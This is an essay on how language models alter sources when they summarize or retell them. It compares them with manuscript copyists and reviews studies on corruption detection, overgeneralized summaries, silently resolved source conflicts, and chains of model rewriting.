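### Logion and improbable words

Logion uses a language model's expectations to find mistakes that copyists left behind. Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Logion*, trained a model on premodern Greek to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. The program hides each word of a text in turn and compares two probabilities:

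ratio = P(transmitted word | context) / P(best similarly spelled alternative | context).

A low ratio means that the transmitted word is improbable and that a small spelling change would give a much more probable one. The program flags the word as a possible corruption, and a scholar decides whether to accept the alternative. This procedure helped the researchers find errors that earlier editors had missed.

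The harder-reading rule can instead favor the improbable word, because it may be the one a copyist would have wanted to change. Some Seneca manuscripts, for example, have the common *nimium* in place of the rarer *mimum*. A similar program for Latin might well flag the correct *mimum* and suggest *nimium*, and it might not flag *nimium* in a manuscript that already had it. Such a program is good at finding mistakes that made the text stranger but tends to miss those that made it more ordinary.

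An editor's odds depend on what the author was likely to write and what copyists were likely to change, but Logion's ratio estimates only the first. Suppose a model assigns the easier reading 20 times the probability of the harder one. If copyists were 4 times as likely to simplify the harder reading as to make the reverse change, the odds still favour the easier reading by 5 to 1, but if they were 100 times as likely, the odds favour the harder reading by 5 to 1.

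Even the estimate of what the author wrote may be biased, because the model learned Greek from texts that copyists had already altered. If copyists often replaced a rare expression, it will be rarer in those texts than in the originals. A scholar can compensate by treating the flag as a reason to check the manuscripts, but a program that automatically accepted every suggestion would probably introduce new harmonizations.

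In a follow-up, *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek and Baselines for Detecting Them*, Brooks, Haubold and colleagues (2024) had an expert judge 1,000 suspicious words. Copyists' errors were harder for the programs to detect than errors from printing or digitization. One would expect this if copyists, who understood the text, tended to make mistakes that still made sense.

### When a summary claims too much

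Leaving out a detail makes a summary wrong if the remaining statement is broader than the source's. Suppose an article reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in 40 men over six weeks. "The drug lowered blood pressure in a small trial" omits the participants' sex and the trial's length, but it is accurate. "The drug lowers blood pressure" is shorter and smoother, but it extends the result to everyone who might take the drug.

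*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. The study looked for changes such as dropping the limits on whom a finding covered, putting a past result in the present tense, or turning a finding into a recommendation. Most of the models broadened the results, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases, and the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones.

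Shortening a text might produce some of this by itself, since qualifications are easy to cut. But human summarizers also have to shorten, and the odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in human ones (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 20 percent of the human summaries had contained one, for example, that odds ratio would imply about 55 percent of the models' summaries, a rate less than three times as high. The comparison suggests that the need to be brief isn't the whole explanation.

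Models also remove qualifications when they rewrite a passage without being asked to summarize it. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) gives an example in which the original reports a weak increase and the rewrite omits "weakly". Another rewrite narrows a claim about Eurasians to "Europeans and East Asians". A researcher would have to count narrowed claims as well as broadened ones before calling the broadening a tendency to harmonize.

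A document may also contradict what a model learned in training. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, along with documents with altered answers. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's false one more than 60 percent of the time. They were less likely to do so when the false answer was more extreme.

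Accepting the false answer is a mistake if the user wants to know the correct dose, but a summary of the document should report the dose the document gives, perhaps with a warning that it looks wrong. The 60 percent figure doesn't measure how often models summarize faithfully, because the task was to answer a question. But if summaries follow the same pattern, the details most likely to disappear are those that conflict most with what the model learned. These may be the details a reader most needs, such as an unusual side effect or a real tenfold overdose in a medical record.

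Copyists had to reproduce the whole text, so their omission rates can't show how much a summarizer should leave out. The comparison is more useful for the statements a summary includes. If a doctor's note gives a dose of 500 milligrams and the summary says the note gives the usual 50, the model has altered its source in much the same way as a copyist who replaced a saying with a more familiar version.

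## Several conflicting sources put into one summary

A summary of one source is wrong if it changes a date. When two sources disagree about the date, a summary that gives only one date contradicts the other source, so the writer has to deal with the disagreement. In the two reports of the warehouse fire, the fire officer gives the date as 14 March and the insurance assessor gives it as 12 March. A summary of both reports could treat the date in five ways.

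| What the summary does | Example | Is it harmonization? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports both sides with attribution | "The fire officer dates the fire to 14 March, the assessor to 12 March." | No |
| Chooses one side silently | "The fire broke out on 12 March." | Only if it presents this as the officer's date too |
| Conflates the two | "The fire broke out on 12 March and flared up again on 14 March." | No, it keeps both dates but invents an event |
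| Retreats to a vaguer statement | "The fire broke out in mid-March." | No, both reports support it |
| Omits the point | "A fire destroyed the warehouse." | No |

Readers learn that the reports disagree only in the first outcome. Most experiments on conflicting sources record only whether both sides appear in the output, so they measure how often disagreement disappears, whether through harmonization or in some other way.

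Kurfali (2026) calls the silent choice "conflict blindness" and distinguishes it from hallucination, in which no source supports the answer. A program that only looks for at least one supporting document would miss conflict blindness. It would approve "The fire broke out on 12 March" because the assessor's report supports it.

The best outcome depends on the kind of conflict, and *ConflictRAG* (2026) proposes a different response for each of three kinds. When facts contradict each other, its program ranks the sources by qualities such as authority and recency. When sources come from different periods, it prioritizes the latest and notes the change. When opinions differ, it presents every view with its source. Choosing a side can therefore be reasonable, but readers still need to know that the sources conflicted.

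Estimates of how often sources conflict depend heavily on what counts as a conflict. The grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) exclude cases where one source is merely more detailed or where the sources add compatible facts. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) classifies 65 percent of 458 search queries as conflicting, but it includes complementary information in that figure, and its creators selected the queries. Only five of the queries involved misinformation. In *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, 57.2 percent of 1,814 real questions led to explicit contradictions among web passages, with an average of almost ten passages per question. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of 25 percent for unambiguous questions that weren't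 limited to one subject area. Even at 25 percent, conflicts would be a routine problem for a program that answers from web searches.

### Finding a conflict in two full texts

A writer can't report a disagreement without noticing it. To measure how well models do this, Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, assembled about 22,000 pairs of texts. Each pair consists of two reviews of the same scientific paper, two reports of the same news event or two political articles on the same subject. The model must copy out:

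- every pair of sentences that overlap, meaning that they give compatible information about the same thing;
- every pair that conflict;
- every sentence whose information is unique to one text.

An average pair of texts contains about eight overlaps, two conflicts and 39 unique sentences, so the conflicts are easy to miss.

Language models also produced the answer key. Two models proposed overlaps and conflicts, and three models voted on each proposal. Three people checked a sample and agreed with 83 to 96 percent of the labels, depending on the category, with the lowest agreement on conflicts. Some of the conflicts are debatable. In one example, an administration says a policy would reduce household costs, then admits it could increase costs for some households. Both could be true if most households saved money.

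The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If two texts contain two conflicts and a model lists four, of which one is right, its precision is 25 percent, its recall is 50 percent and its F1 is 33 percent.

Hossain and Karmaker tested 14 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. The best, Gemma-4-31B, scored 75.55 and 76.75 percent on the sentences unique to each text, 61.13 percent on overlaps and 48.58 percent on conflicts. To find out why conflicts were so hard, they made the task easier in two ways. In one test, they asked a model whether two sentences conflicted. In the other, they gave it all the relevant sentences from both texts and asked it to match them. The table gives the F1 scores for conflicts.

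| Model | Judging a given pair (%) | Matching given sentences (%) | Searching the full texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 58.91 | 45.25 | 1.23 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 55.75 | 59.00 | 7.54 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 75.07 | 46.52 | 18.53 |
| Phi-4-14B | 86.52 | 79.38 | 30.33 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.28 | 74.93 | 48.58 |

Phi-4-14B is almost as good as Gemma at recognizing a conflict between two sentences shown together, but much worse at finding one in full texts, which are what a model receives when it writes a summary. If the summary shows no disagreement, the model may never have connected the two conflicting sentences. A copyist who harmonized from memory, by contrast, must have connected the passage in front of him with its parallel, even if he did so without thinking.

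The scores exaggerate the gap somewhat. Judging a pair is a yes-or-no question, so a model can score fairly well by guessing, but it would score almost nothing by guessing in a search of two full texts. The search also requires near-exact copying. In 22.7 percent of 300 Gemma errors across all the categories, the model found relevant material but copied the wrong stretch or reworded it. Another 21.7 percent were plain misses, and in 13.3 percent the model matched the wrong sentences.

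The models might also have done better with more reasoning. Hossain and Karmaker turned off the models' built-in reasoning because it produced very long outputs without improving the results in a pilot study. Prompting the models to work step by step raised Qwen-3-32B's score on conflicts from 31.57 to 44.11 percent, although it slightly lowered Gemma's. Training on the benchmark's own examples helped more, bringing Qwen-3-8B to 50.82 percent, above the untrained Gemma. A quarter of the examples produced most of that improvement. The difficulty is therefore partly a lack of training on this task.

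The benchmark can't measure how often a model would report a conflict between sources that agree, because nearly every pair of texts without a conflict was removed. A summarizer that invents disagreements would also mislead its readers.

### Answers that mention only one side

In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (2025), Kurfalı and Östling inserted three incompatible statements into Wikipedia text of about 5,000 words, then asked language models ordinary questions about it. For instance, the capital of the fictional Xaltruvia was Dralveth in one sentence, Fyrundell in another and Zequarith in a third. Across ten models, 82.6 percent of the answers named a single candidate, 14.2 percent named more than one, and 3.1 percent declined to answer or expressed uncertainty.

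Gemma-2-9b named a single candidate 98.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. In a pilot with 50 texts, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently identified the contradiction and usually did not pick a candidate. Kurfalı and Östling left both models out of the main experiment, partly to save money, so the overall figures exclude the best performers.

A second experiment, described in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026), gave worse results. Each text was a collection of news articles in which two sentences gave different surnames for, say, the original singer of a band. Twelve models each answered 2,400 questions about texts of roughly 1,000 words and another 2,400 about texts of roughly 25,000 words. On the shorter texts, no model gave both names more than 23 times (about 1 percent). GPT-5.2 gave both names 0 times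 on the shorter texts and 13 times on the longer ones.

However, the prompt ended with "Answer with only the full name", which is almost an instruction to give one name. Östling and Kurfalı also ran the reasoning models at their lowest setting. When they removed the short-answer instruction in a smaller test, the models reported more conflicts but still missed a large majority. The 1 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a summary would mention both sides, but the instruction explains only part of why the models missed conflicts.

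There is less evidence about products people use every day. In September 2025, Liu and colleagues asked the search assistant Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated. It retrieved reliable pages that differed on the question, then strongly recommended vaccination for everyone without mentioning medical exceptions such as allergies. One query can't show how often this happens.

*Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports an audit of five search systems, which differed sharply in the sources they cited and in how selectively they used them. Selective use may hide a disagreement, but an omitted source could also just repeat the others. Google sometimes shows disagreement by accident. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found that, for questions about baby care and pregnancy, the AI-written answer at the top of the page could be inconsistent with the highlighted extract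 from a single website. Readers could see that the two answers differed but had to work out why themselves.

### Majorities and repeated copies

If a model mentions only one side, it may simply be following the majority. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this separately from repetition. They gave 13 open models conflicting tables of facts about fictional people, buildings and events, and asked multiple-choice questions. They then measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of an answer:

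effect of the sources = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | sources not named).

Most of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The researchers then had social media users, the weakest kind of source, contradict a government agency, and strengthened the users' side in three ways.

| Change to the social media side | Average change in the effect (percentage points) |
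|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 |

A second copy of the table changed the models' preference about as much when it came from the same user as when it came from a new one. Adding a second user without a second copy had little effect. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and only slightly to the number of people behind it. An editor would make the same mistake by counting a hundred descendants of one lost manuscript as a hundred independent witnesses.

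Kurfalı and Östling's experiment also supports this. When one of the three statements appeared five times, the odds that Llama-3.1-8B would choose it were 63 times as high as when it appeared once. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, they were only 2.3 times as high, but size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-32B was slightly more affected than Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are for one arrangement of the statements, and the results were different for other arrangements.

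Schuster and colleagues also told the models to judge the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking of sources. Training Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without the repeated table worked better. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2 percent in a test with a government source and an unattributed table.

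The models had to choose between two answers, and the researchers measured probabilities instead of reading generated text. When they added the option "Can't be answered", most models still gave it a low probability, although Qwen2.5-32B averaged 59.4 percent when no source was named. A model that could write a full sentence might behave differently. Repetition is common in web searches, though, because many sites reprint the same press release or news agency report. The reprinted version would have an advantage even if every reprint came from one mistaken original.

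### Source order, language and learned expectation

The order of the sources also affects which side a model chooses. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), six models answered biomedical questions using one correct and one incorrect document. Swapping the order of the two documents changed 11.4 to 25.2 percent of the answers, depending on the model. All six were more accurate when the correct document came first, though the difference for Qwen3.5-9B was small enough to be due to chance.

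Other experiments found an advantage for the last source. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) reports that models relied more on whichever assertion came immediately before the question. In Kurfalı and Östling's tests, some models favoured later statements and others earlier ones, and the spacing of the statements could reverse the preference. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning models are generally less sensitive to order than other models. No single rule fits these results, so an experimenter should run every conflict in both orders. Otherwise a preference for the first document could look like a preference for its content.

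Östling and Kurfalı used the same kind of control for language. For example, they wrote one of two conflicting sentences in English and the other in Chinese, then swapped the languages. If the model's answer changed with the swap, it probably depended on language. Most models ignored information in Russian more often than chance would predict, and models tended to favour information in the language of the question. A summary of international news could therefore omit one side of a dispute because of the language in which that side was reported.

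Learned expectation also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Copyists replaced unfamiliar wording with a version they remembered, and a model might likewise choose the source that fits its training. Yet models also gave one-sided answers about Xaltruvia, a place they had never encountered. Even there, they favored some invented names over others. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, was much less likely to choose "Zequarith" than "Dralveth".

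For real subjects, the influence of training depends on how much the model already knows. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* estimates each source's influence as an odds ratio, with higher numbers meaning more influence. For Llama-3.1-8B before it was trained to follow instructions, the model's own knowledge scored 23.4 on commonsense questions and a document's assertion scored 6.1. On mathematical word problems, the model's knowledge scored 9.2 and the document's assertion scored 46.9. Without help, the model answered 62 percent of the commonsense questions correctly but only 32 percent of the mathematical ones, so it may have relied more on the document because its own answers were less certain.

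Repetition, order, language and expectation help explain which side a model follows, but not why it leaves out the other. A model could use the assessor's date and still mention the officer's.

### Instructions and length limits

A model may leave out one side of a conflict because it wasn't asked for both. Östling and Kurfalı cite earlier work in which the best models found about 60 percent of planted contradictions when prompted to look for them. In their own short-answer test, the figure was 1 percent. The tests differ in other ways, but such a large gap suggests that the task matters a great deal.

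Liu and colleagues tested instructions on a task closer to summarizing. They gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 controversial subjects and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. One prompt didn't mention conflicts, a second told the model to be cautious and acknowledge them, and a third added detailed rules, including one to attribute information to its source. A program then split each report into individual claims and compared each claim with every page. A report's score is the share of its claims that at least one page supports and at least one contradicts, so a lower score is better.

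| Model | No mention of conflicts | Brief instruction | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The instructions made little difference to the scores, and the detailed rules made Qwen3-32B's score worse. But the scoring method may have hidden an improvement, because it can penalize a report for doing what the detailed rules ask. Suppose a report says that the fire officer gives 14 March and the assessor gives 12 March. The program could split this into two claims, each supported by one source and contradicted by the other, and count both against the report. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the results suggestive. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that instructions don't work.

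Length limits are a natural explanation for omissions, but a less convincing one for a silent choice between two sources. "The officer gives 14 March and the assessor 12 March" is three words longer than "The fire broke out on 12 March." Hossain and Karmaker's pairs of texts contain an average of about two conflicts, so even a short summary would usually have room for them. Dozens of disagreements among ten sources would be harder to fit in. A direct test would give a model the same sources with several length limits and record which of the five outcomes occurred at each.

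### Merging opinions before writing

Disagreements of opinion should be handled somewhat differently, because the writer doesn't have to decide who is right. If most critics praise a film's plot and a few dislike it, an accurate summary gives both views in roughly that proportion. Jay DeYoung and colleagues (2024) asked whether summarizers of several documents really synthesize them. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper as part of the evidence that models can drift toward a false consensus.

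Their remedy settles the overall opinion before a model writes the summary. It works as follows:

1. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads each review and records whether the critic was positive or negative about aspects such as the plot, script and pacing.
2. A program considers every possible combination of verdicts and calculates how far each combination is from the critics' opinions.
3. It chooses the combination with the smallest total distance, or averages the best ones if several are tied.
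4. A second model turns the result into sentences and then into a paragraph.

In symbols, if K₁, ..., Kₙ are the opinions in the n reviews and d measures disagreement, the program looks for the combination ω that minimizes

D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), ..., d(ω, Kₙ)),

where f combines the separate distances into one number.

Aghaebe and colleagues tested this on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, where about 40 percent of films had critics with opposite views on at least one aspect. They compared it with two methods that leave the merging to the language model. Fusion-of-N prompts the model to combine all the reviews directly, and question prompting has it answer questions about the reviews first. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on several criteria. The table shows the scores for contrast, or how clearly a summary represented disagreement among the critics.

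| Model that wrote the summary | Fusion-of-N | Question prompting | Belief merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3B | 1.18 | 1.95 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA-8B | 3.25 | 2.13 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 2.78 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 2.66 | 6.71 |

Belief merging greatly improved the summaries from the two LLaMA models but made little difference to the Qwen models when compared with Fusion-of-N. GPT-5 also did well with Fusion-of-N, scoring 6.66. The researchers also inspected 50 films, chosen because the methods had produced clearly different scores, and their findings agreed with the pattern.

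Part of the improvement may come from the 72-billion-parameter model that read the reviews for LLaMA-3B in belief merging. With the other methods, LLaMA-3B read them itself. A fairer comparison would use LLaMA-3B to extract the opinions for belief merging too, or give the larger model's notes to every method.

The merging step may also remove some disagreement. Suppose three critics like the plot, two dislike it, and the program picks the verdict that the fewest critics disagree with. Two disagree with "good plot" and three with "bad plot", so the program picks "good plot", as a majority vote would. Under this rule, it would record a mixed reception only in a tie. Aghaebe and colleagues present belief merging as an alternative to majority voting, but whether it keeps a minority view depends on how the program measures and combines the distances. A summary that leaves out the two critics who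 disliked the plot could also seem to have plenty of contrast because it praises the plot and criticizes the pacing.

### Keeping each claim tied to its source

One way to handle factual conflicts is to keep both statements and record where each came from, which Guan (2026) calls claim-anchored provenance in *Attributable by Construction*. Guan's program splits every document into short claims and stores the exact quotation behind each one. It then groups claims that mean the same thing and links those that contradict each other. A language model writes the summary from a selection of these claims and must end every sentence with the labels of the claims it used. The program checks each sentence against the quotations and repairs or deletes any sentence that fails.

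A program that groups claims by general meaning would rate "30 killed" and "47 killed" as very similar, and merging them would hide the conflict before the summary is written. Guan therefore merges two claims only if each implies the other. Without this check, the precision of the grouping fell from 90 to 71 percent.

Guan tested claim-anchored provenance on 245 news stories from DiverseSumm, a collection designed to include diverse and conflicting reports. A summary received credit for a conflict only if it stated both sides and attributed each to a document that contained it. Claim-anchored provenance did this for 61 percent of the known conflicts, compared with 22 percent for a method that selects passages before writing and 18 percent for a model that wrote its summary and citations in one step. That model typically gave a single consensus value.

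This is the most direct evidence about silent resolution, because it comes from actual summaries and the measure requires the first of the five outcomes. It doesn't show how the 82 percent of conflicts that the one-step model didn't report were divided among the other four outcomes, or which part of Guan's method was responsible. The program searches for contradictions before writing, which should help if models mainly fail to find them, as Hossain and Karmaker's results suggest. But Guan also set it to present both sides of any conflict it selected. Giving the one-step model a list of the contradictions, or just the instruction to present both sides, would separate the two effects.

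The method costs about eight times as much as a single request and adds about 65 seconds per summary. In a separate test, people needed 9 seconds to check a claim instead of 31, mostly because the citations pointed to short passages instead of whole documents. The extra expense and delay may be worthwhile for a medical or legal summary that somebody will check, but probably not for one that people only skim. The stored quotations don't guarantee accuracy, since the program can misread a passage or fill in the wrong name or date when it rewrites a claim to stand alone.

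An easier remedy is to check for conflicts after the first draft. Liu and colleagues had models answer questions from web pages, showed them any conflicts the team's scoring program had found, and asked them to try again. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite's accuracy rose from 84.85 to 88.96 percent, compared with 86.78 percent when the prompt only asked for careful use of evidence. Because the questions were multiple choice, the result doesn't show whether the warnings would make a summary mention both sides.

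### Removing sources that disagree

Some systems deliberately remove disagreement. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, propose filtering out unreliable sources before writing the summary. In their example, a tourist asks what to do in Paris. Three pages warn of severe weather, while two promote an outdoor amusement park. A summary that gave both sides equal weight could be dangerous, particularly if the promotional pages contain hidden instructions to the model.

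Their program writes a draft from the other sources, splits it into claims and records whether each source supports or contradicts them. It then scores each pair of sources:

score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on two different claims.

The second term prevents a source from earning a high score by supporting everything. The program averages the scores and writes the final summary only from sources that score above a threshold. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, honest reporting gives a source the highest expected score.

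One assumption is that sources make their errors independently. If two of the three weather pages had copied a mistaken bulletin from the third, all three would agree only because they shared the bulletin, and all could score well. A single page with the correct forecast might then fall below the threshold, and the tourist would never learn of it. An editor would try to find out whether the three pages had a common exemplar before counting them as three witnesses.

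## Chains of retelling, in theory and experiment

When one model summarizes another model's summary, it inherits the first model's mistakes and may add its own. It can't check the original unless somebody provides it. Psychologists have long studied the same process in people, using chains in which each person retells the previous person's version.

### Bartlett's chains and later studies of people

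Frederic Bartlett, a British psychologist, described the best-known early experiments in his 1932 book *Remembering*. In a method he called serial reproduction, one person read a story and reproduced it from memory, the next person read that version and did the same, and so on. According to *Bartlett (1932), stories*, part of the documentation for Dallinger, a program that runs behavioural experiments, the stories took on features of the participants' own culture.

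Later psychologists often credited Bartlett with showing that memory always distorts. In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall argue that he never made such an unqualified claim. He thought that people understand new material by relating it to what they already know, so they should remember familiar kinds of material fairly well. *The serial reproduction of an urban myth* tests this prediction. Over five reproductions, the Vanishing Hitchhiker, a widely known legend, survived better than "The War of the Ghosts", the unfamiliar Native American story that Bartlett had used. The two stories differ in other ways too, but the result fits the idea that retelling moves a story toward the familiar, since the legend was familiar from the start.

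An experiment with word lists shows that simple forgetting can look like such a movement. In *Bartlett revisited*, people studied lists of related words and then recalled them, sometimes adding an expected word that had not been on the list, such as "sleep" after studying "bed" and "rest". As the lists passed from person to person, the number of original words fell sharply while the number of these added words stayed steady, so the added words made up a growing share of each list.

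Bartlett also asked the same people to recall a story repeatedly. Bergman and Roediger, in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, noted that nobody had replicated those results before their attempt. Their criticism doesn't apply to Bartlett's chains, which used a new person at each step.

### Why a chain can converge on what its members expect

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out mathematically where such a chain leads. They were interested in languages, which each generation learns from the speech of the one before. Their learners follow Bayes' rule. Each begins with a prior, the probability it gives to every possible language before hearing anything. After hearing some sentences, it combines the prior with this evidence to get a posterior, its updated probabilities. If h is a language and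 d is the set of sentences,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).

The learner then picks a language at random, with each language's chance equal to its posterior probability. The learner produces new sentences in that language, and the next learner hears only those. The same mathematics applies to retelling if h is what a person believes the story to be and d is the version they read.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that the languages in such a chain eventually occur with the probabilities in the prior, whatever the first learner heard. To see why, suppose that the current learner's language already follows the prior. The sentences d then occur with probability

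P(d) = Σ P(d | h) × P(h), summed over every language h.

The next learner picks language i with probability

Σ P(i | d) × P(d), summed over every d,

which equals P(i), the prior probability of i. Once the chain has reached the prior, it therefore stays there. A standard theorem about random processes does the rest, because under the conditions below every starting point leads to the same long-run probabilities.

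If the prior gives two versions probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, a chain that has converged in this sense still switches between them. At any late step, about 70 percent of a large number of chains will have the first version. Giving each learner more evidence slows convergence but doesn't change these long-run figures.

The proof assumes that:

- each learner receives only its immediate predecessor's output;
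- all learners have the same prior and follow the same rules for learning and producing;
- they pick from the posterior at random instead of always choosing the most probable option;
- the chain can get from any version to any other, so that no version is a trap, and it doesn't run in a fixed cycle.

If learners always choose the most probable option, the outcome also depends on how much information passes between them. The result no longer applies if every learner can consult the original, because the first assumption then fails. This is a good reason to keep the source available in a pipeline.

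Some evidence suggests that people behave as the theorem predicts. Kalish and colleagues (2007) had participants learn a relationship between two quantities, and each person's answers were used to teach the next. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the chains reached a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relationship they began with. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) applies the same idea to spoken sentences, and describes the process as gradually changing a body of text to better match what people expect others to say.

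A language model's learned expectation plays a similar role to a prior, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the theorem to infer a model's prior from chains of its outputs. But a model that rewrites a paragraph isn't necessarily sampling from a posterior, and its chains may also break the last assumption. If the model always selects the most probable token, each text leads to exactly one next text. Unless the texts keep growing, the chain must then end in an unchanging text or a repeating cycle, and which text or cycle it reaches can depend on the starting text.

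*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such cycles. Open and commercial models paraphrased human-written texts 15 times in succession, and the paraphrases came to repeat a small set of versions instead of moving further and further from the originals. Changing the settings or alternating between models only slightly disrupted the pattern.

### A chain with two readings

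Nothing in the following example requires Bayesian learners. It needs only two readings and fixed chances of changing from one to the other. Suppose the source has a harder reading, such as Luke's bare "Father", and that at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming an easier one, such as "Our Father in heaven". The reverse change has a 1 percent chance. In the long run, the share of chains with the harder reading is

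0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) = 1/11, or about 9 percent.

Griffiths and Kalish give this formula for a choice between two languages. The same analysis shows how fast the chains get there. At each step, the distance from the long-run share shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.89. For chains that start with the harder reading,

share after n steps = 1/11 + 10/11 × 0.89ⁿ.

| Steps | Harder reading, if the source had it (%) | Harder reading, if the source had the easier one (%) |
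|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 4 |
| 10 | 37 | 6 |
| 20 | 18 | 8 |
| Long run | 9 | 9 |

Each copyist or model in this example preserves the harder reading nine times out of ten, which might look acceptable in a single-step test. After ten steps, almost two thirds of the chains have lost it. After twenty, the two columns are only ten percentage points apart, so the final text is weak evidence of which reading the source had.

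A reading that is present after ten steps may have disappeared and come back. The chance that it survives all ten steps without interruption is 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9 percent, but 37.4 percent of chains have it after ten steps. So in about 2.6 percent of chains, the reading was lost and a later change restored it by chance.

The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the two chances, while the speed at which chains approach it depends on their sum. If the chances were 1 percent and 0.1 percent, the long-run share would still be 9 percent, but the harder reading would survive in 90 percent of chains after ten steps. If changes of any kind are rare, a strong tendency to harmonize can therefore do little damage in a short pipeline.

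If the reverse change is impossible, the harder reading eventually disappears from every chain. Omissions often work this way. Once a summary has dropped a witness's name, the next model can restore it only by guessing.

### Attractors in tone, difficulty and length

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested whether passing a text along a chain of language models moves it toward particular kinds of text. They used six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. The first model received a text written by a person, and each later one received the previous output with the same instruction. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. For every model and instruction, the researchers ran five chains of 50 steps from each of 20 starting texts.

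They scored each output for toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was), positivity, difficulty and length. An attractor is a value toward which chains move from different starting points. To find one, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts the final score from the initial one:

final score = I + s × initial score.

The attractor's position is the score that this line leaves unchanged, I / (1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. Suppose a text that takes 8 years of schooling to read ends at 11 years, and one that takes 20 ends at 14. The line then has s = 0.25 and I = 9, so the attractor is at 9 / 0.75 = 12 years. Its strength is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which means that both texts moved three quarters of the way to 12.

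Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this measure. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and quickly fell almost to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B tended to lengthen them. Attractor positions estimated from the first ten steps were a reasonable guide to the results after 50.

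Comparing models after a single step could be misleading. On one task, Mistral-7B's first output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but by the ninth output Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

The strength measure records how little the final score depends on the initial one, which isn't quite the same as convergence. If a chain scattered its texts at random, the final scores would have no relation to the initial ones, so s would be near zero and the "attractor" would have a strength near 1. The toxicity scores form a narrow cluster near zero, which rules out random scattering in their case, but the strength figure alone wouldn't rule it out.

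The fall in toxicity resembles harmonization because it moves texts toward a general norm. But these scores describe whole texts, so they can't show whether a chain replaced an insult with a milder word or dropped the sentence that contained it. Changes in length are even weaker evidence of harmonization, because a text can become shorter without agreeing better with anything.

### Translation chains that lose the facts

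*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) examined facts instead of tone. Its chains translated an English text into another language and back 100 times. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each ran these chains on 150 extracts from book summaries, 150 from film scripts and 150 from news articles, using six languages in turn. Another model measured factual accuracy by splitting each output into small claims and checking them against the original.

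Texts that went through French, German or Dutch lost little, while those that went through Thai usually lost the most. The decline was steeper for Mistral than for Llama. In the most complicated chains, where the two models shared the work and the text passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order in each round, about 5 percent of the claims were still accurate after ten rounds.

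One Llama chain through Thai began with a story about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the fiftieth, the bus had received compensation, and by the hundredth, a small car had received it.

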